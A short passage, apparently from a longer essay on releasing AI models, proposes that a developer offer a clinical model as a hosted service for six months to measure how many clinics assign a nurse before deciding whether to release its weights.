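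The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for six months first, and measure how many clinics assign a nurse while it can still restrict the ones that don't. The people who later download the model may be less careful than paying customers, so the measured rate may be too high for them. If most paying customers had not assigned a nurse, the developer would find out while it could still decide not to release the weights.
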